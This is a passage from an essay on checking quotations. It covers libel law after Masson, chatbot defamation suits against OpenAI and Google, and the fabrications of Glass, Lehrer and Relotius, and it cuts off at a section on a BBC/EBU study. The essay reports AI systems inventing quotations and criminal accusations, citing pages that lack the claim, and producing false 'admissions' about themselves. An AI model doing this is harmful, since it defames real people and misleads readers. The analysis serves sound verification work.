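Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, thought the majority had made a simple matter complicated. He argued that a writer who puts words in quotation marks is claiming that someone said them, and a writer who knows otherwise has knowingly published a falsehood. Under the majority's rule, White wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." He treated whether the lie did any harm as a separate question, and he would have thrown out a case over an invented remark about contact lenses. He answered the objection that reporters can't remember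 exact words by saying that they could write the story without quotation marks.

The ruling let a jury consider five passages but did not decide whether Malcolm had libelled anyone. Two trials followed. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the second jury found some of the quotations false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel required, so Malcolm won.

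### Testing wording, meaning or both

The Court's rule is a minimum for avoiding liability, and it applies only when a quotation may have hurt somebody's reputation. The New Yorker requires backup material for every quotation before publication, including flattering and trivial ones. That requirement concerns evidence and doesn't limit how many words a writer may change. But a checker with Malcolm's tapes would have found that six passages weren't on them, and would then have had to decide how far to trust typed notes with no originals. OCCRP's general rule against quoting verbatim from notes alone is stricter, and close to White's advice.

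Libel law requires much less of language models than good practice does. The chatbot's invented sentence in which Dana Whitlock puts public safety first makes her sound responsible, so she would struggle to show any injury. A developer who cared only about libel could ignore most invented quotations.

Software that checks a quotation's meaning but not its wording will accept a faithful paraphrase in quotation marks. The Supreme Court's rule can excuse such a paraphrase, but it still gives readers words the speaker never used. The software's results will also be inconsistent, as the courts' were when two lower courts and the Supreme Court compared the same passages with the same tapes and disagreed about whether the meaning had changed.

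A test of wording is more predictable. It would reject "it sounded better", a harmless change, but the writer could easily fix that by printing "just liked it". The test has more trouble with passages like the last of the six. A program that looked up each sentence separately would find "he had the wrong man" on the tape and pass it. The program needs to search for the whole quotation as one continuous passage and require a visible mark wherever the writer has left something out. Even then, a mark shows only that words are missing, so someone still has to judge whether the omission changes the meaning.

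A software checker should therefore test wording first, and test meaning only in the quotations that match. Courts can excuse a difference in wording when the meaning is similar, but this is rarely necessary for a program, which can copy the right words from the source or remove the quotation marks. Kennedy's reasons for leniency concern speech, memory and handwriting, and mostly don't apply when the source is a document that a computer can search. The checker should still allow some differences in quotations from recorded interviews, because a transcript needs punctuation and may contain mistakes.

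### Chatbots in court

The main lawsuits against chatbot makers concern false statements about people and companies, mostly without quotation marks. But judges have asked, as in *Masson*, what a reader would take the words to mean and who knew they were false.

OpenAI won the first major American ruling. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies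 three independent grounds for the ruling.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact. The court relied on ChatGPT's repeated warnings about errors and on the fact that the complaint was dated later than the model's training data, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and that he admitted he had not believed this answer. This ground depends heavily on Riehl having been an unusually wary reader.

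The second ground was that Walters could not show fault. He offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's place would have used, so he could not show negligence. He also could not show actual malice, since nothing indicated that anyone at the company had reason to expect this particular falsehood. The third ground was that he failed to establish damages.

Google relied on *Walters* when the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, noted that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she had to accept Starbuck's allegations and ask only whether he could possibly prove them. She did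 not know what warnings Google's users had seen, so she could not dismiss the suit because of the disclaimers. Delaware law also doesn't require a reader to have believed a defamatory statement.

Notice to Google mattered more. Starbuck had complained publicly to the company in 2023 and 2024, and its legal department received two letters from him shortly before the first of the 22 outputs. Adams reasoned that if the right people at Google knew of the falsehoods and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. She added that courts have also treated fabricated sources as possible evidence of actual malice.

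Another part of the decision rests on weaker material. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams would not rule out, before any evidence was in, that the system could understand its own design and report on it accurately. Yet a chatbot generates an admission the same way it generates an accusation, and without server logs or internal documents the figure is very weak evidence. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) notes that Delaware's rules are also unusually favorable to plaintiffs at this stage. It also explains why Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect a company from liability for text its AI writes.

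Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have a stronger claim. Its complaint alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. No such suit existed, and none of the pages that Google linked to mentioned one. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the false statement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes these losses and the company's apparent status as a private figure as considerable advantages over earlier plaintiffs. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it, and did not rule on the merits.

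In September 2026, a judge in Illinois allowed part of a defamation suit against Google by James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, to proceed. Keene alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", when the Wikipedia article said no such thing. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended October complaint lists further false statements from 2026, long after he says he told Google about the problem. According to Mealey's, Google had argued in January that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact.

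A Munich court has gone furthest, issuing a preliminary injunction in May 2026 that bars Google from repeating false claims about two publishers (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). The judges treated the AI Overviews as Google's own new statements and rejected Google's argument that users could check them. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* adds that the sources Google cited did not support the claims. Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling* that Google is appealing.

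### What a developer would have to do

None of the American rulings holds a developer liable or requires a technical safeguard, and the Munich order is under appeal. Still, the decisions suggest which precautions would matter in court.

Warnings help, but a developer can't count on them. They helped defeat the claim in Georgia, but there was also evidence that one reader had seen them and disbelieved the answer. They did not end Starbuck's case at the outset. A process for handling complaints looks more important. In *Masson*, Knopf published the book knowing that its subject had called the article defamatory, and the Supreme Court left open whether that made the publisher liable. A developer who receives a specific complaint and does nothing is in a similar position. A chatbot's falsehood is harder to correct than a printed page, though, because the model writes a new answer for each user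 and may repeat the falsehood in different words.

What counts as reasonable care is still unsettled. Walters lost on negligence partly because he had no standard to hold OpenAI to. As checking tools become cheaper and more common, a later plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have used one. The most obvious tool would check that a cited page contains the claim attached to it. In the Wolf River, Keene and Munich disputes, the plaintiffs said or the court found that the cited page did not contain the claim, and a program could have compared the two without any other information about the people involved.

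## Stephen Glass and Jonah Lehrer: forged notes and missing sources

Checking a quotation against a writer's notes works only if the notes are genuine. In the late 1990s Stephen Glass, an associate editor at the Washington political magazine The New Republic, invented quotations and forged notes to match them. Jonah Lehrer, a popular science writer, put invented Bob Dylan quotations into a 2012 book. He didn't forge anything to support them, because nobody had asked him where the quotations came from.

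### Checking at The New Republic

The New Republic came late to fact-checking. In an article from the late 1980s, reposted as *Are You Completely Bald* (2005), its writers cheerfully admitted that the magazine had missed out on the whole culture of fact-checking, but doubted that it did much worse than magazines that spent heavily on checkers.

The New Republic had few fact-checkers in Glass's time. Charles Lane, the editor who fired Glass, recalled perhaps two people checking 10 to 15 stories in a couple of days, according to Silver's *You couldn't make it up* (2003). They were young and on entry-level pay. Poynter (2024) reports that when a writer's notes were the source for something, the magazine assumed the writer had done the work. A New Yorker checker would normally have phoned the source as well.

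The Supreme Court of California's *In re Glass* (2014), which refused Glass permission to practise law, summarizes testimony by Joseph Landau, one of the checkers, about checking Glass's work. When Glass couldn't verify a fact, he would promise to phone the source himself, and he soon came back with confirmation and updated material. Landau took this as a sign that the checking was working. The checkers thought Glass unusually accurate because his notes were so thorough. Glass also tended to delay the check until the last minute, when the checkers had to rush and couldn't do it face to face.

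Glass knew the fact-checking system because he had worked in it. Robertson's *Shattered Glass at The New Republic* (1998) says he had been an assistant editor, in effect a fact-checker. *Hello, My Name Is Stephen Glass, and I'm Sorry* (2014), Hanna Rosin's account of meeting her former colleague and close friend again, says he had run the checking department. Commonweal mentions a report that he even helped set up the department's procedures.

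Glass began in June 1996 by making up an unnamed source who compared a congressman to an elementary school "super hall monitor". In the CBS News interview *Stephen Glass*, he remembered thinking that the article would be perfect if he just had the exact quotation he wanted. Later he invented people, organizations and whole events. He said he rarely got angry letters because the people he invented couldn't write any.

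### The file behind "Hack Heaven"

Glass made up everything in "Hack Heaven," which appeared in the issue dated May 18, 1998. The article described a 15-year-old, Ian Restil, who broke into the computers of a "big-time software firm" called Jukt Micronics and posted its employees' salaries on its website. The company tried to hire him instead of going to the police, and he negotiated through an agent for hackers. The article also mentioned a recent hackers' conference in Bethesda, Maryland.

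To support it, he produced:

- notes of interviews that never took place;
- a website for Jukt Micronics, with a letter complaining about the article;
- voicemail and email accounts for his sources;
- business cards;
- a newsletter, supposedly published by a National Assembly of Hackers;
- a phone number for the company, which was really his brother's cell phone.

Glass also got his brother to impersonate a source. According to the Supreme Court of California, he forged the notes, cards, voicemail box, website and newsletters at home in one night, after Lane challenged him about the article. The request for proof prompted the forgery. Jason Zengerle, who had checked "Hack Heaven" before publication, told Poynter that he wished he had pressed Glass instead of taking his word.

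### How Penenberg looked for the company

Adam Penenberg covered hackers for Forbes Digital Tool, a website owned by Forbes magazine. His editor wanted to know how a political weekly had beaten him to the story. Penenberg assumed at first that the story was true. When it began to look wrong, he still thought somebody might have duped Glass, as he recalled in Barnett and Feit's podcast episode *This New Republic Piece?*. He didn't have Glass's notes, so he looked for the traces a real company would have left.

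Penenberg asked hackers he trusted about the conference and about hackers with agents, and none of them had heard of either. He searched the web for Jukt Micronics and found nothing. His *lies, damned lies, and fiction* (1998) describes what he tried next. The Software Publishers Association couldn't help. California's tax board said the company had never paid any taxes, and the secretary of state's office had no record of it as a corporation, limited liability company or limited partnership. The company had no phone listing in any of the state's 15 area codes. The only reference to Jukt Micronics in the news database Lexis-Nexis was Glass's own article.

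"It's tough proving a negative," Penenberg wrote, and some of these searches are stronger evidence than others. A real firm in 1998 might have had no website or trade association membership. But a large software company could hardly have done business in California without leaving a trace at the tax board, in the corporate register or in the phone book.

Penenberg and his colleagues listed every claim in the article on a whiteboard and worked through them. Glass had written that law enforcement officials in Nevada ran radio advertisements telling companies not to deal with hackers. The Las Vegas police, the state highway patrol, four of the state's largest radio stations and the city editors of two newspapers knew nothing about the advertisements. Glass had also written that 21 states were considering a Uniform Computer Security Act, but the national body that works on uniform state laws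 knew of no such act.

On Friday, May 8, Forbes presented its findings to Lane, who hadn't known of any problem. Penenberg's *Forbes smokes out fake New Republic story on hackers* (1998) quotes Lane as saying that Forbes's inquiries had triggered his own. Penenberg also questioned Glass about the article, fact by fact, for about an hour. Glass kept admitting to small failings, such as a fact he hadn't checked or a number he couldn't find, to protect the larger lie. He also kept sending new evidence, including a business card that looked to Penenberg as if it came from a copy shop. Penenberg had to check every item on it.

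Lane dialled the numbers Glass gave him and reached strange voicemails. He emailed Restil and got odd answers. A less suspicious editor might have been reassured that somebody was replying. The Jukt website was on AOL's pages for ordinary members, which no Silicon Valley company would have used. When Glass took Lane to the building in Bethesda where the conference had supposedly been held, a person working there said no such event had happened. On Saturday Lane confronted Glass with evidence that Glass's brother had posed as a source. Glass confessed, and Lane fired him.

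### Twenty-seven of 41 articles

The magazine investigated for a month and found made-up material in 27 of the 41 articles Glass had written for it, according to CBS News' *Writer Fabricated 27 of 41 Stories*. It considered six of them entirely or almost entirely invented, while the other 21 mixed real reporting with invention. One of those 21 was a November 1997 article about the Clinton administration's crime policy. Its subject was real, but the Los Angeles Times' *Magazine Apologizes for Fabricated Articles* reports that Glass had invented a foundation, a Republican poll and a former police officer named Donny Tye as sources.

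The count was probably too low. Glass later testified that all but a handful of his articles contained fabrications. When he applied to become a lawyer in California, he listed four such articles that Lane had never suspected and four more that Lane had suspected but Glass had declined to admit.

The magazine's staff had tried hard to find them all. They spent weeks re-reporting his work, underlining phrases in blue if they were true, red if they were false and pencil if nobody could tell. They couldn't settle some of the anonymous quotations. In an article about motivational posters, an unnamed man at the University of Pennsylvania calls the conflict over them "a quiet, brutal war". An editorial assistant at the magazine told Hughes, for *Through a Glass Darkly*, that there was no way to verify the quotation. By then the staff knew that Glass was a fabricator and that parts of the article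 were false, but they couldn't prove that he had invented this man.

### Notes written by the person being checked

Lane told Silver that the checking failed because Glass actively deceived the checkers, because they were his friends, and because there were too few of them. Zengerle adds that catching Glass would have meant accusing a colleague of fraud in an office of only 10 or 15 people. In Barnett and Feit's *Former New Republic Editor Chuck Lane on Shattered Glass and Stephen Glass*, Lane has since called such an accusation very dangerous unless the proof is complete. He thinks most people accept what's on the page until somebody shows it to be wrong.

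All of that made Glass's fraud easier, but more checkers using the same method might have passed the same quotations. Claas Relotius later deceived a far larger fact-checking department at Der Spiegel. Glass's checkers compared his article with his own notes, so a match showed only that he had been consistent. When they wanted confirmation from a source, he supplied that too, or said the source was "so deep and so dark" that they had asked not to be called again.

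Rolling Stone hired Glass to write about D.A.R.E., a drug-education program, after reading his article on the program in The New Republic. Glass's *Letter to D.A.R.E. from Stephen Glass* (2008), a reposted apology from January 1999, says that he referred Rolling Stone's checkers to that article or to the sources cited in it. The article contained many of the same fabrications, so the checkers were indirectly relying on Glass himself. The Believer recalls that Michael Kinsley, a former editor of The New Republic, once mocked magazine checkers for accepting a fact because it had appeared in a newspaper, although newspapers employ no checkers themselves.

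The evidence for a quotation therefore has to come from somewhere the writer doesn't control. A writer's backup material is still useful, because it shows a checker where to look and can expose carelessness or dishonesty. Janet Malcolm's tapes counted against her because they didn't contain the disputed quotations. But even a detailed file can't clear a writer who is willing to forge it. At U.S. News & World Report, writers marked each fact with a letter and attached a document or a source's phone number, according to WNYC Studios' *Check Yourself*. Glass could have faked either, so a checker would have had to find out independently whose number it was.

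### What an ordinary phone call would have caught

Glass never delivered an article that the magazine Mother Jones had commissioned for its July 1998 issue, and the magazine re-checked some of his old work instead. Cox's *Half Full of It* reports the results for two organizations from his articles.

The first was the Union of Concerned Santas and Easter Bunnies, supposedly founded by a former shopping-mall Santa named Richard Claus. News databases and a directory of associations had no trace of it, and Claus had no phone listing in South Carolina, where he was said to live. A spokeswoman for a Santa training school said the union was plausible only "if you're a nut." The other was Successories Hurt Employees, a group opposed to one company's motivational posters. Neither the company's chief executive nor a journalist who had written about the posters knew of it. These checks took no special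 skill, but the Mother Jones staff already knew what they were looking for, and it is easy in hindsight to feel, as they did, that Glass would never have fooled them.

Other inventions were harder to test. In a 1996 article, Glass claimed to have been riding with a taxi driver called Imran when a passenger robbed him at knifepoint. Scocca's *Faking it* (1998) points out that Imran had no verifiable last name and supposedly didn't bother to call the police, so Glass's account was the only evidence.

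| Invention | Whom a checker could have called | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Jukt Micronics | California's secretary of state | No record of the company |
| Union of Concerned Santas and Easter Bunnies | Its founder, through a phone directory | No listing |
| Empty minibar bottles at a conservative conference | The hotel | Possibly that the rooms had no minibars |
| An anti-Semitic slur by a computer company's employee | The company | Perhaps a denial, but no proof |
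| Anonymous women's and officials' claims about the presidential adviser Vernon Jordan | Jordan | Perhaps a denial, but no proof |
| Imran and the robbery | Nobody | Nothing to check |

A phone call would have exposed most of the named organizations as fake, if the checker had looked up the number themselves. It would have done little to verify anonymous speakers. An editor has to learn who an anonymous speaker is and contact them independently, or leave the quotation out.

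Some of the evidence came to the magazine unsolicited. In May 1997 it printed a letter from the chairman of the American Conservative Union, who said that the hotel in Glass's article about young conservatives had no minibars. A representative of the actor Alec Baldwin disputed another article, and Glass rejected the complaint in print. According to Rosin, Michael Kelly, who edited the magazine before Lane, wrote to one critic accusing him of lying and demanding an apology. The magazine trusted Glass over his critics, even when it could have checked a complaint by calling a hotel.

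### Lehrer's missing sources

Lehrer's *Imagine*, a bestselling book about creativity, opens with Bob Dylan writing "Like a Rolling Stone" in 1965. Michael Moynihan, a freelance journalist who knew Dylan's interviews well, couldn't find a source for several of the quotations in that chapter. He published his account, *Jonah Lehrer's Deceptions*, in the online magazine Tablet in July 2012.

Moynihan found no record of one of the quotations, in which Dylan says of creativity, "It's just this sense that you got something to say." Lehrer altered another. In the 1967 documentary *Dont Look Back*, Dylan tells a reporter that he just writes his songs and that they have no great message. Lehrer printed a version of this and added a sentence, "Stop asking me to explain", which isn't in the film. The addition made Dylan sound more defiant and suited Lehrer's picture of an artist who couldn't account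 for his own ideas.

Moynihan spent about three weeks asking Lehrer for his sources. Lehrer said that Dylan's manager, Jeff Rosen, had given him access to unreleased footage from a Martin Scorsese documentary. Moynihan couldn't watch the footage, so he asked Rosen, who had no record of dealing with Lehrer. Lehrer attributed other lines to Dylan's radio show and to an interview in a printed collection, but they weren't there. He finally admitted that he had been unable to find the original sources, had panicked and had lied. Lehrer resigned from The New Yorker, where he had recently become a staff writer, and his publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, withdrew the book.

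Checkers at The New Republic had asked Glass for proof and accepted his forgeries, whereas Lehrer seems to have needed no proof until a reader asked for it after publication. Book publishers rarely employ fact-checkers. They usually have the author guarantee in the contract that the book is accurate, and an author who wants it checked normally has to pay for that. Lawyers may read a book for libel, but they are unlikely to object to an invented remark about songwriting. Publishers still work this way, and in 2026 Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* appeared with quotations that AI had invented.

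A magazine checker would have begun by asking Lehrer where each quotation came from. Watching one scene of *Dont Look Back* would have exposed the sentence added to the quotation from that film. For the quotations with no source, Lehrer would have had to admit the gap or lie before publication, and a checker who then contacted Rosen would have discovered the lie. A blank space in a list of sources would also have been a warning. In a 2013 speech, Lehrer promised to record his interviews and to have all his future writing fully fact-checked and footnoted.

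### Asking a model where a quotation came from

Like Glass's notes, a chatbot's account of where it found a quotation comes from the party being checked, and it may be as invented as the quotation. Even a correct account is weak evidence until somebody follows it to a document that the model didn't write. If the chatbot has fetched a real article, the article is the evidence, and the chatbot's description only helps a checker find it.

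Asking for more detail may prompt more fabrication. Rosin remembers Glass telling her about a Monica Lewinsky memorabilia convention he had invented. She liked a joke about a doll and asked for more details like that, and he came up with several, including a condom named after Lewinsky. Glass told her that "the normal editing process wound up directing the fabrications." A user who asks a chatbot for the rest of an interview may direct its fabrications in much the same way.

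Software can copy Penenberg by ignoring the model's explanation and searching newspaper archives, transcripts and public records for the quoted words. It also has to check where each result came from. When Penenberg searched Lexis-Nexis for Jukt Micronics, the only hit was Glass's own article, and a program that simply counted hits would have recorded the company as found.

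## Claas Relotius: invented sources at a magazine with about 60 checkers

Stephen Glass deceived a handful of junior checkers at a small magazine, but Claas Relotius deceived the German news weekly Der Spiegel. Its checking department was probably the largest in the world, according to *Inside the World’s Largest Fact Checking Operation* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2010). In December 2018 Der Spiegel announced that Relotius, one of its most admired reporters, had invented people, scenes and conversations. He had written or co-written about 60 articles for the magazine. Fehrle writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of them were incorrect or completely falsified.

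### What the department could check

The department grew out of a press archive. In *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*, Janssen describes how it worked when he led it. The checkers, many of them with doctorates, specialized in subjects such as politics, economics or science. They underlined every verifiable fact on the page proof, marked it as correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and looked for better sources than the writer's. When time was short, they started with dates, names, job titles and quotations. A 2008 thesis at the University of Hamburg counted 1,153 corrections in a single issue. Apart from spelling and style, the checkers corrected 449 errors and 400 imprecise passages.

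The checkers relied heavily on a database of press articles and documents, which was suited to checking public statements. A science checker told CJR that his colleagues on politics would look up whether Angela Merkel, then chancellor, had already said the same thing to another newspaper. The checkers could not use the database to verify what a stranger had told a Spiegel reporter in private.

Under the guidelines, checkers needed the writer's permission to contact the subject of an article. Janssen adds that in practice they often spoke to sources. But CJR's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) quotes a spokesman saying after the scandal that the process "does not include contacting any subjects of articles". On either account, nobody was required to call the subject, which was the check most likely to expose an invented interview.

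Press reports usually put the number of checkers at 60 or 70. *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of the commission that investigated the fraud at Der Spiegel, puts the checking department's staff at about 80, about 50 of whom verified articles. Few of them ever checked Relotius's work. He wrote for the Society desk, which specialized in reportage, long narrative articles built from scenes. Since 2001 the desk had had its own checker, with one half-time colleague. This checker handled the desk's articles wherever they took place and rarely consulted the department's specialists. The rules also required less effort on descriptions of places and social settings in reportage. Because Relotius's articles mostly went through one checker, the case is poor evidence of what 50 checkers can catch.

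### The border militia

In November 2018 Der Spiegel published "Jaegers Grenze" ("Jaeger's Border"). For the article, freelancer Juan Moreno reported on migrants travelling through Mexico, while Relotius described an Arizona militia that supposedly hunted them. Moreno was surprised that Relotius had got access so quickly, because a photographer who had worked in the area for 20 years never had. When Moreno saw the layout, he found that the man Relotius called Chris Jaeger appeared in a New York Times article as Chris Maloof.

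Moreno sent his doubts to the checker in confidence. The checker replied that he was responsible only for the normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. Moreno then phoned Matthias Geyer, who ran the Society desk. By Moreno's account, Geyer told him that he was either executing a colleague or executing himself. Moreno followed up with written evidence, including Maloof's Instagram profile. The commission concluded that anyone in charge could have exposed Relotius at that point by having the claims checked, for instance by contacting Maloof. The editors instead gave Moreno's email to Relotius and asked him for a written reply. They put off a meeting until December because Relotius was going on holiday.

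On November 30 Moreno drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to see Tim Foley, whom the article calls "Nailer", and showed him a picture of Relotius. Foley said he didn't know him. Four days later Maloof said the same and showed the camera the backs of his hands, which didn't have the tattoos Relotius had described. Meanwhile, Der Spiegel had printed a cover story on climate change with scenes by Relotius set in Kiribati, a Pacific island state he had never visited.

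Even Moreno's videos didn't settle the matter. Relotius altered an email from Foley's wife so that it seemed to prove he had met Foley, then showed it to the editors. She had written to ask how he could describe the militia without having been there. Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become an editor-in-chief, thought the email was strong evidence and wondered what Moreno might have offered the two men. To show how easily Relotius could have faked such messages, Moreno had a friend create an email address that differed by one digit from that of another supposed militiaman. The magazine received an email from it "confirming" the article and confessing to three killings.

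Moreno also suggested searching Relotius's work email for the original message from Foley's wife. Two days later the magazine opened the account and found it. Relotius confessed that day.

### Fergus Falls

Relotius spent 38 days in Fergus Falls, Minnesota, for a March 2017 article about a town that had voted for Donald Trump. Two residents, Michele Anderson and Jake Krohn, researched his claims for a year, according to MPR News' *German reporter messes with Fergus Falls, now he's out of a job* (2018). They published their findings in the week the scandal broke. That account, Kirchick, in *Germany’s leading magazine published falsehoods about American life*, and Pulse describe these errors:

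| What Relotius wrote | What was true | Where a checker could have asked or looked |
|---|---|---|
| 70.4% of the town voted for Trump | 62.6% did | Election results |
| The cinema still sold out screenings of *American Sniper*, years after its release | It did not | The cinema |
| A forest loomed near the town | There was no such forest | A map |
| Neil Becker worked in a local coal mine | Neither he nor the mine existed | A map, or the city |
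| A sign at the entrance to town read "Mexicans Keep Out" | There was no such sign | The city, or any resident |
| The city administrator was obsessed with guns and had never seen the ocean | The portrait was false | The administrator |
| Residents held a Super Bowl party | It did not happen | The supposed guests |

The vote share and the forest were the kind of fact the department existed to check. Schuler's *Telling it like it is* adds that Relotius got distances wrong. An archive would have been less help with the sign, since it would be unlikely to record that a sign didn't exist, but a call to the city could have settled several of these claims. DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star* (2018) reports that two community leaders told the magazine "a call would have sufficed". Anderson had tweeted at the magazine within weeks of publication, calling the article an "insulting excuse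 for journalism", but nobody there noticed.

### How Relotius avoided detection

Many of Relotius's subjects were hard for a checker in Hamburg to reach because they lived abroad, often in obscurity, and some were in prison or a war zone. He also tried to stop Der Spiegel from translating his work into English or publishing it online. The commission documented such attempts for six articles, including the one about Fergus Falls. Without a translation, most of the people he wrote about could not read what he had quoted them as saying. Even the Turkish photographer who worked with him on an article about two Syrian children did not read it until shortly before DW's report, because it was in German.

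Relotius mixed his inventions with real people and events. In 2015 he wrote about Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman who had used a First World War grenade as a vase. The grenade was real, and he had emailed her and spoken to her briefly by phone. But he appears to have taken many of his details from British newspapers, including a false claim that the grenade was still live. If a checker had asked Rawlins only whether she had spoken to him, she would have said yes. The Irish Times' *‘Say it like it isn’t’* also describes his precise, often banal details, which Der Spiegel prized as proof that its reporters had been close to events.

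Relotius steered the checker's attention as well. He asked for help with minor points and said there was no need to check others because he had them from the local police. When no document existed, he cited his own observations or files he claimed to have read on the spot. CJR reports that, like Glass, he forged evidence, setting up email addresses and Facebook accounts for invented sources. His editors accepted his excuses about lost recordings and notes.

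Relotius's reputation discouraged questions. He won about 40 journalism prizes, which reassured his editors. When the commission asked experienced reporters whether his run of extraordinary stories had surprised them, many said they had thought he was simply better than they were. In 2017 colleagues at the magazine's television arm interviewed a boy from one of his articles and found that the boy's name, prison and family didn't match the article. They accepted Relotius's explanations and investigated no further, partly because they assumed that the documentation department had verified the article. According to Schuler, prize jurors later said that they had also relied on the department.

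### The commission and its reforms

The commission found no evidence that anyone else at the magazine had known of the fraud. It blamed a taste for stories with neat plots, pressure to win prizes, the isolation of the Society desk, failures in checking and poor handling of mistakes. Relotius refused to speak to the commission. Two of its three members worked for Der Spiegel, but the findings they published were highly damaging to the magazine.

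The magazine missed a warning in 2015, when a reader emailed it a detailed list of errors he had found in the grenade article with a simple Google search. He said he never got a reply. The documentation department's own managers concluded that very careful work could have uncovered Relotius's fabrications if the checkers had been sceptical of him from the start.

The magazine had already moved the Society desk's articles to the relevant subject specialists. The commission's other proposals included:

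- a recording or an approved text of every interview, and proof that the reporter had visited the places described;
- an extended check of one randomly chosen article a week;
- one article a week with no check at all, so that writers would have to work as if nobody would catch their mistakes;
- an extended check before a writer could enter an article for a major prize;
- investigation of complaints by desk heads or checkers, never by the writer alone;
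- an ombuds office for readers and staff whose warnings went unheard.

Three years after the scandal, Fehrle, who had served on the commission, wrote that the magazine had adopted stricter rules for documenting research and created the ombuds office. She believed nobody could repeat Relotius's deception if the staff followed the rules, but added that pessimists might say only that faking had become "much more costly". She did not say in that account whether the random checks took place.

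### Could a check have caught him?

Some people at the magazine doubted that any checking system could stop a determined fraud. Fichtner wrote that journalists don't normally consider that a colleague might deliberately cheat. Hudson Institute's *How America's scornful elites helped one of the worst media liars ever* quotes Steffen Klusmann, the incoming editor-in-chief, as saying it was "most likely that no one could have discovered this". The blogger ayjay, in *advice for Der Spiegel*, called the problem "basically insoluble". Relotius had described the music playing in a Mississippi abortion clinic, and a checker in Hamburg could not know what he had heard there. Sending a second person on every trip would cost too much.

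That is a good argument about the music, but it doesn't excuse the rest. Moreno exposed the border story by finding two men named in it and asking whether they had met Relotius. For another article, Relotius invented a phone conversation with the parents of the American football player Colin Kaepernick, and Kaepernick's lawyer denied it when Moreno asked. Relotius also described a woman who travelled the United States to witness executions. Kirchick argues that a diligent checker would at least have contacted her to confirm that she existed.

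A magazine can't investigate every article like this, which is why the commission proposed drawing one at random. Each Wednesday an app would choose a page number, and the checkers would ask the writer of whatever was due to appear there for notes, photographs, recordings and contact details. Long articles would come up more often. Suppose an issue has 120 pages and a reportage fills six of them. Its chance of selection is 6/120, or 5%. If a writer fabricates n such articles, the chance that the draw selects at least one is:

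1 − 0.95ⁿ

By the fourteenth article this is just over 50%, and by the sixtieth it is about 95%. For 60 one-page articles it would be only 39%. Relotius wrote both long and short pieces, so his risk would have been somewhere in between. A low-effort check of a few articles can therefore be a serious threat to a habitual fabricator, though it offers little protection against someone who fabricates once.

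The calculation optimistically assumes that the extended check always exposes a fake. Under the proposal, writers would know that the draw had picked their article and would supply the contact details themselves, so Relotius could have given the checkers one of his fake Facebook accounts. The checkers would need to find the person independently, as Moreno found Foley.

### Private speech and little-known people

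Contacting a source can show whether a conversation took place, but it is much less reliable for establishing the exact words. Geyer and Moreno disagree even about what Geyer said on the phone. In Moreno's version, Geyer said nothing about execution and accused him of trying to destroy a talented young colleague's life. The commission printed both versions because it had no way to choose between them. If a reporter puts a remark from an unrecorded conversation in quotation marks, a checker can rarely prove or disprove the wording. The proposed rule requiring a recording or an approved text would address this by making the writer create a record at the time.

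The lack of a record gives an invented quotation the most protection when genuine ones wouldn't leave a record either. Let f be the share of quotations that are invented and c the share of a person's genuine remarks that an archive contains. If the archive never contains invented ones, the chance that a quotation is invented when a search finds nothing is:

f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − c)]

A failed archive search is useful evidence that a quotation was invented only if the archive holds much of what the speaker says. Suppose one quotation in ten is invented. If the archive holds 90% of what a chancellor says, failing to find a quotation raises the chance that it was invented from 10% to about 53%. If the archive holds 5% of what Dana Whitlock, the fictional roads commissioner, says, the chance rises only to 10.5%.

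Little-known people can still be checked. Hardly anyone outside Fergus Falls knew its city administrator, but a checker could have called his office or his neighbours and asked whether he had ever seen the ocean. After the scandal, Der Spiegel sent another reporter, who spent nearly four days interviewing people and produced a very different account of the town, according to the Star Tribune's *German magazine takes another shot at accurately profiling Fergus Falls*. A checker who asks people in a small town can often get answers that no archive contains. A program that can only search documents should therefore report a quotation from someone like Whitlock as unverified rather than false, and pass it to a person who can phone her.

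## The broadcasters' study of 2025: how often AI assistants misquote

The cases of Glass, Lehrer and Relotius show how invented quotations get past editors, but not how common such quotations are. In a large 2025 study, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check the answers of four AI assistants, including any direct quotations. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025) reports that 12% of the answers that quoted somebody had a significant problem with a quotation.

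### How the journalists judged the answers

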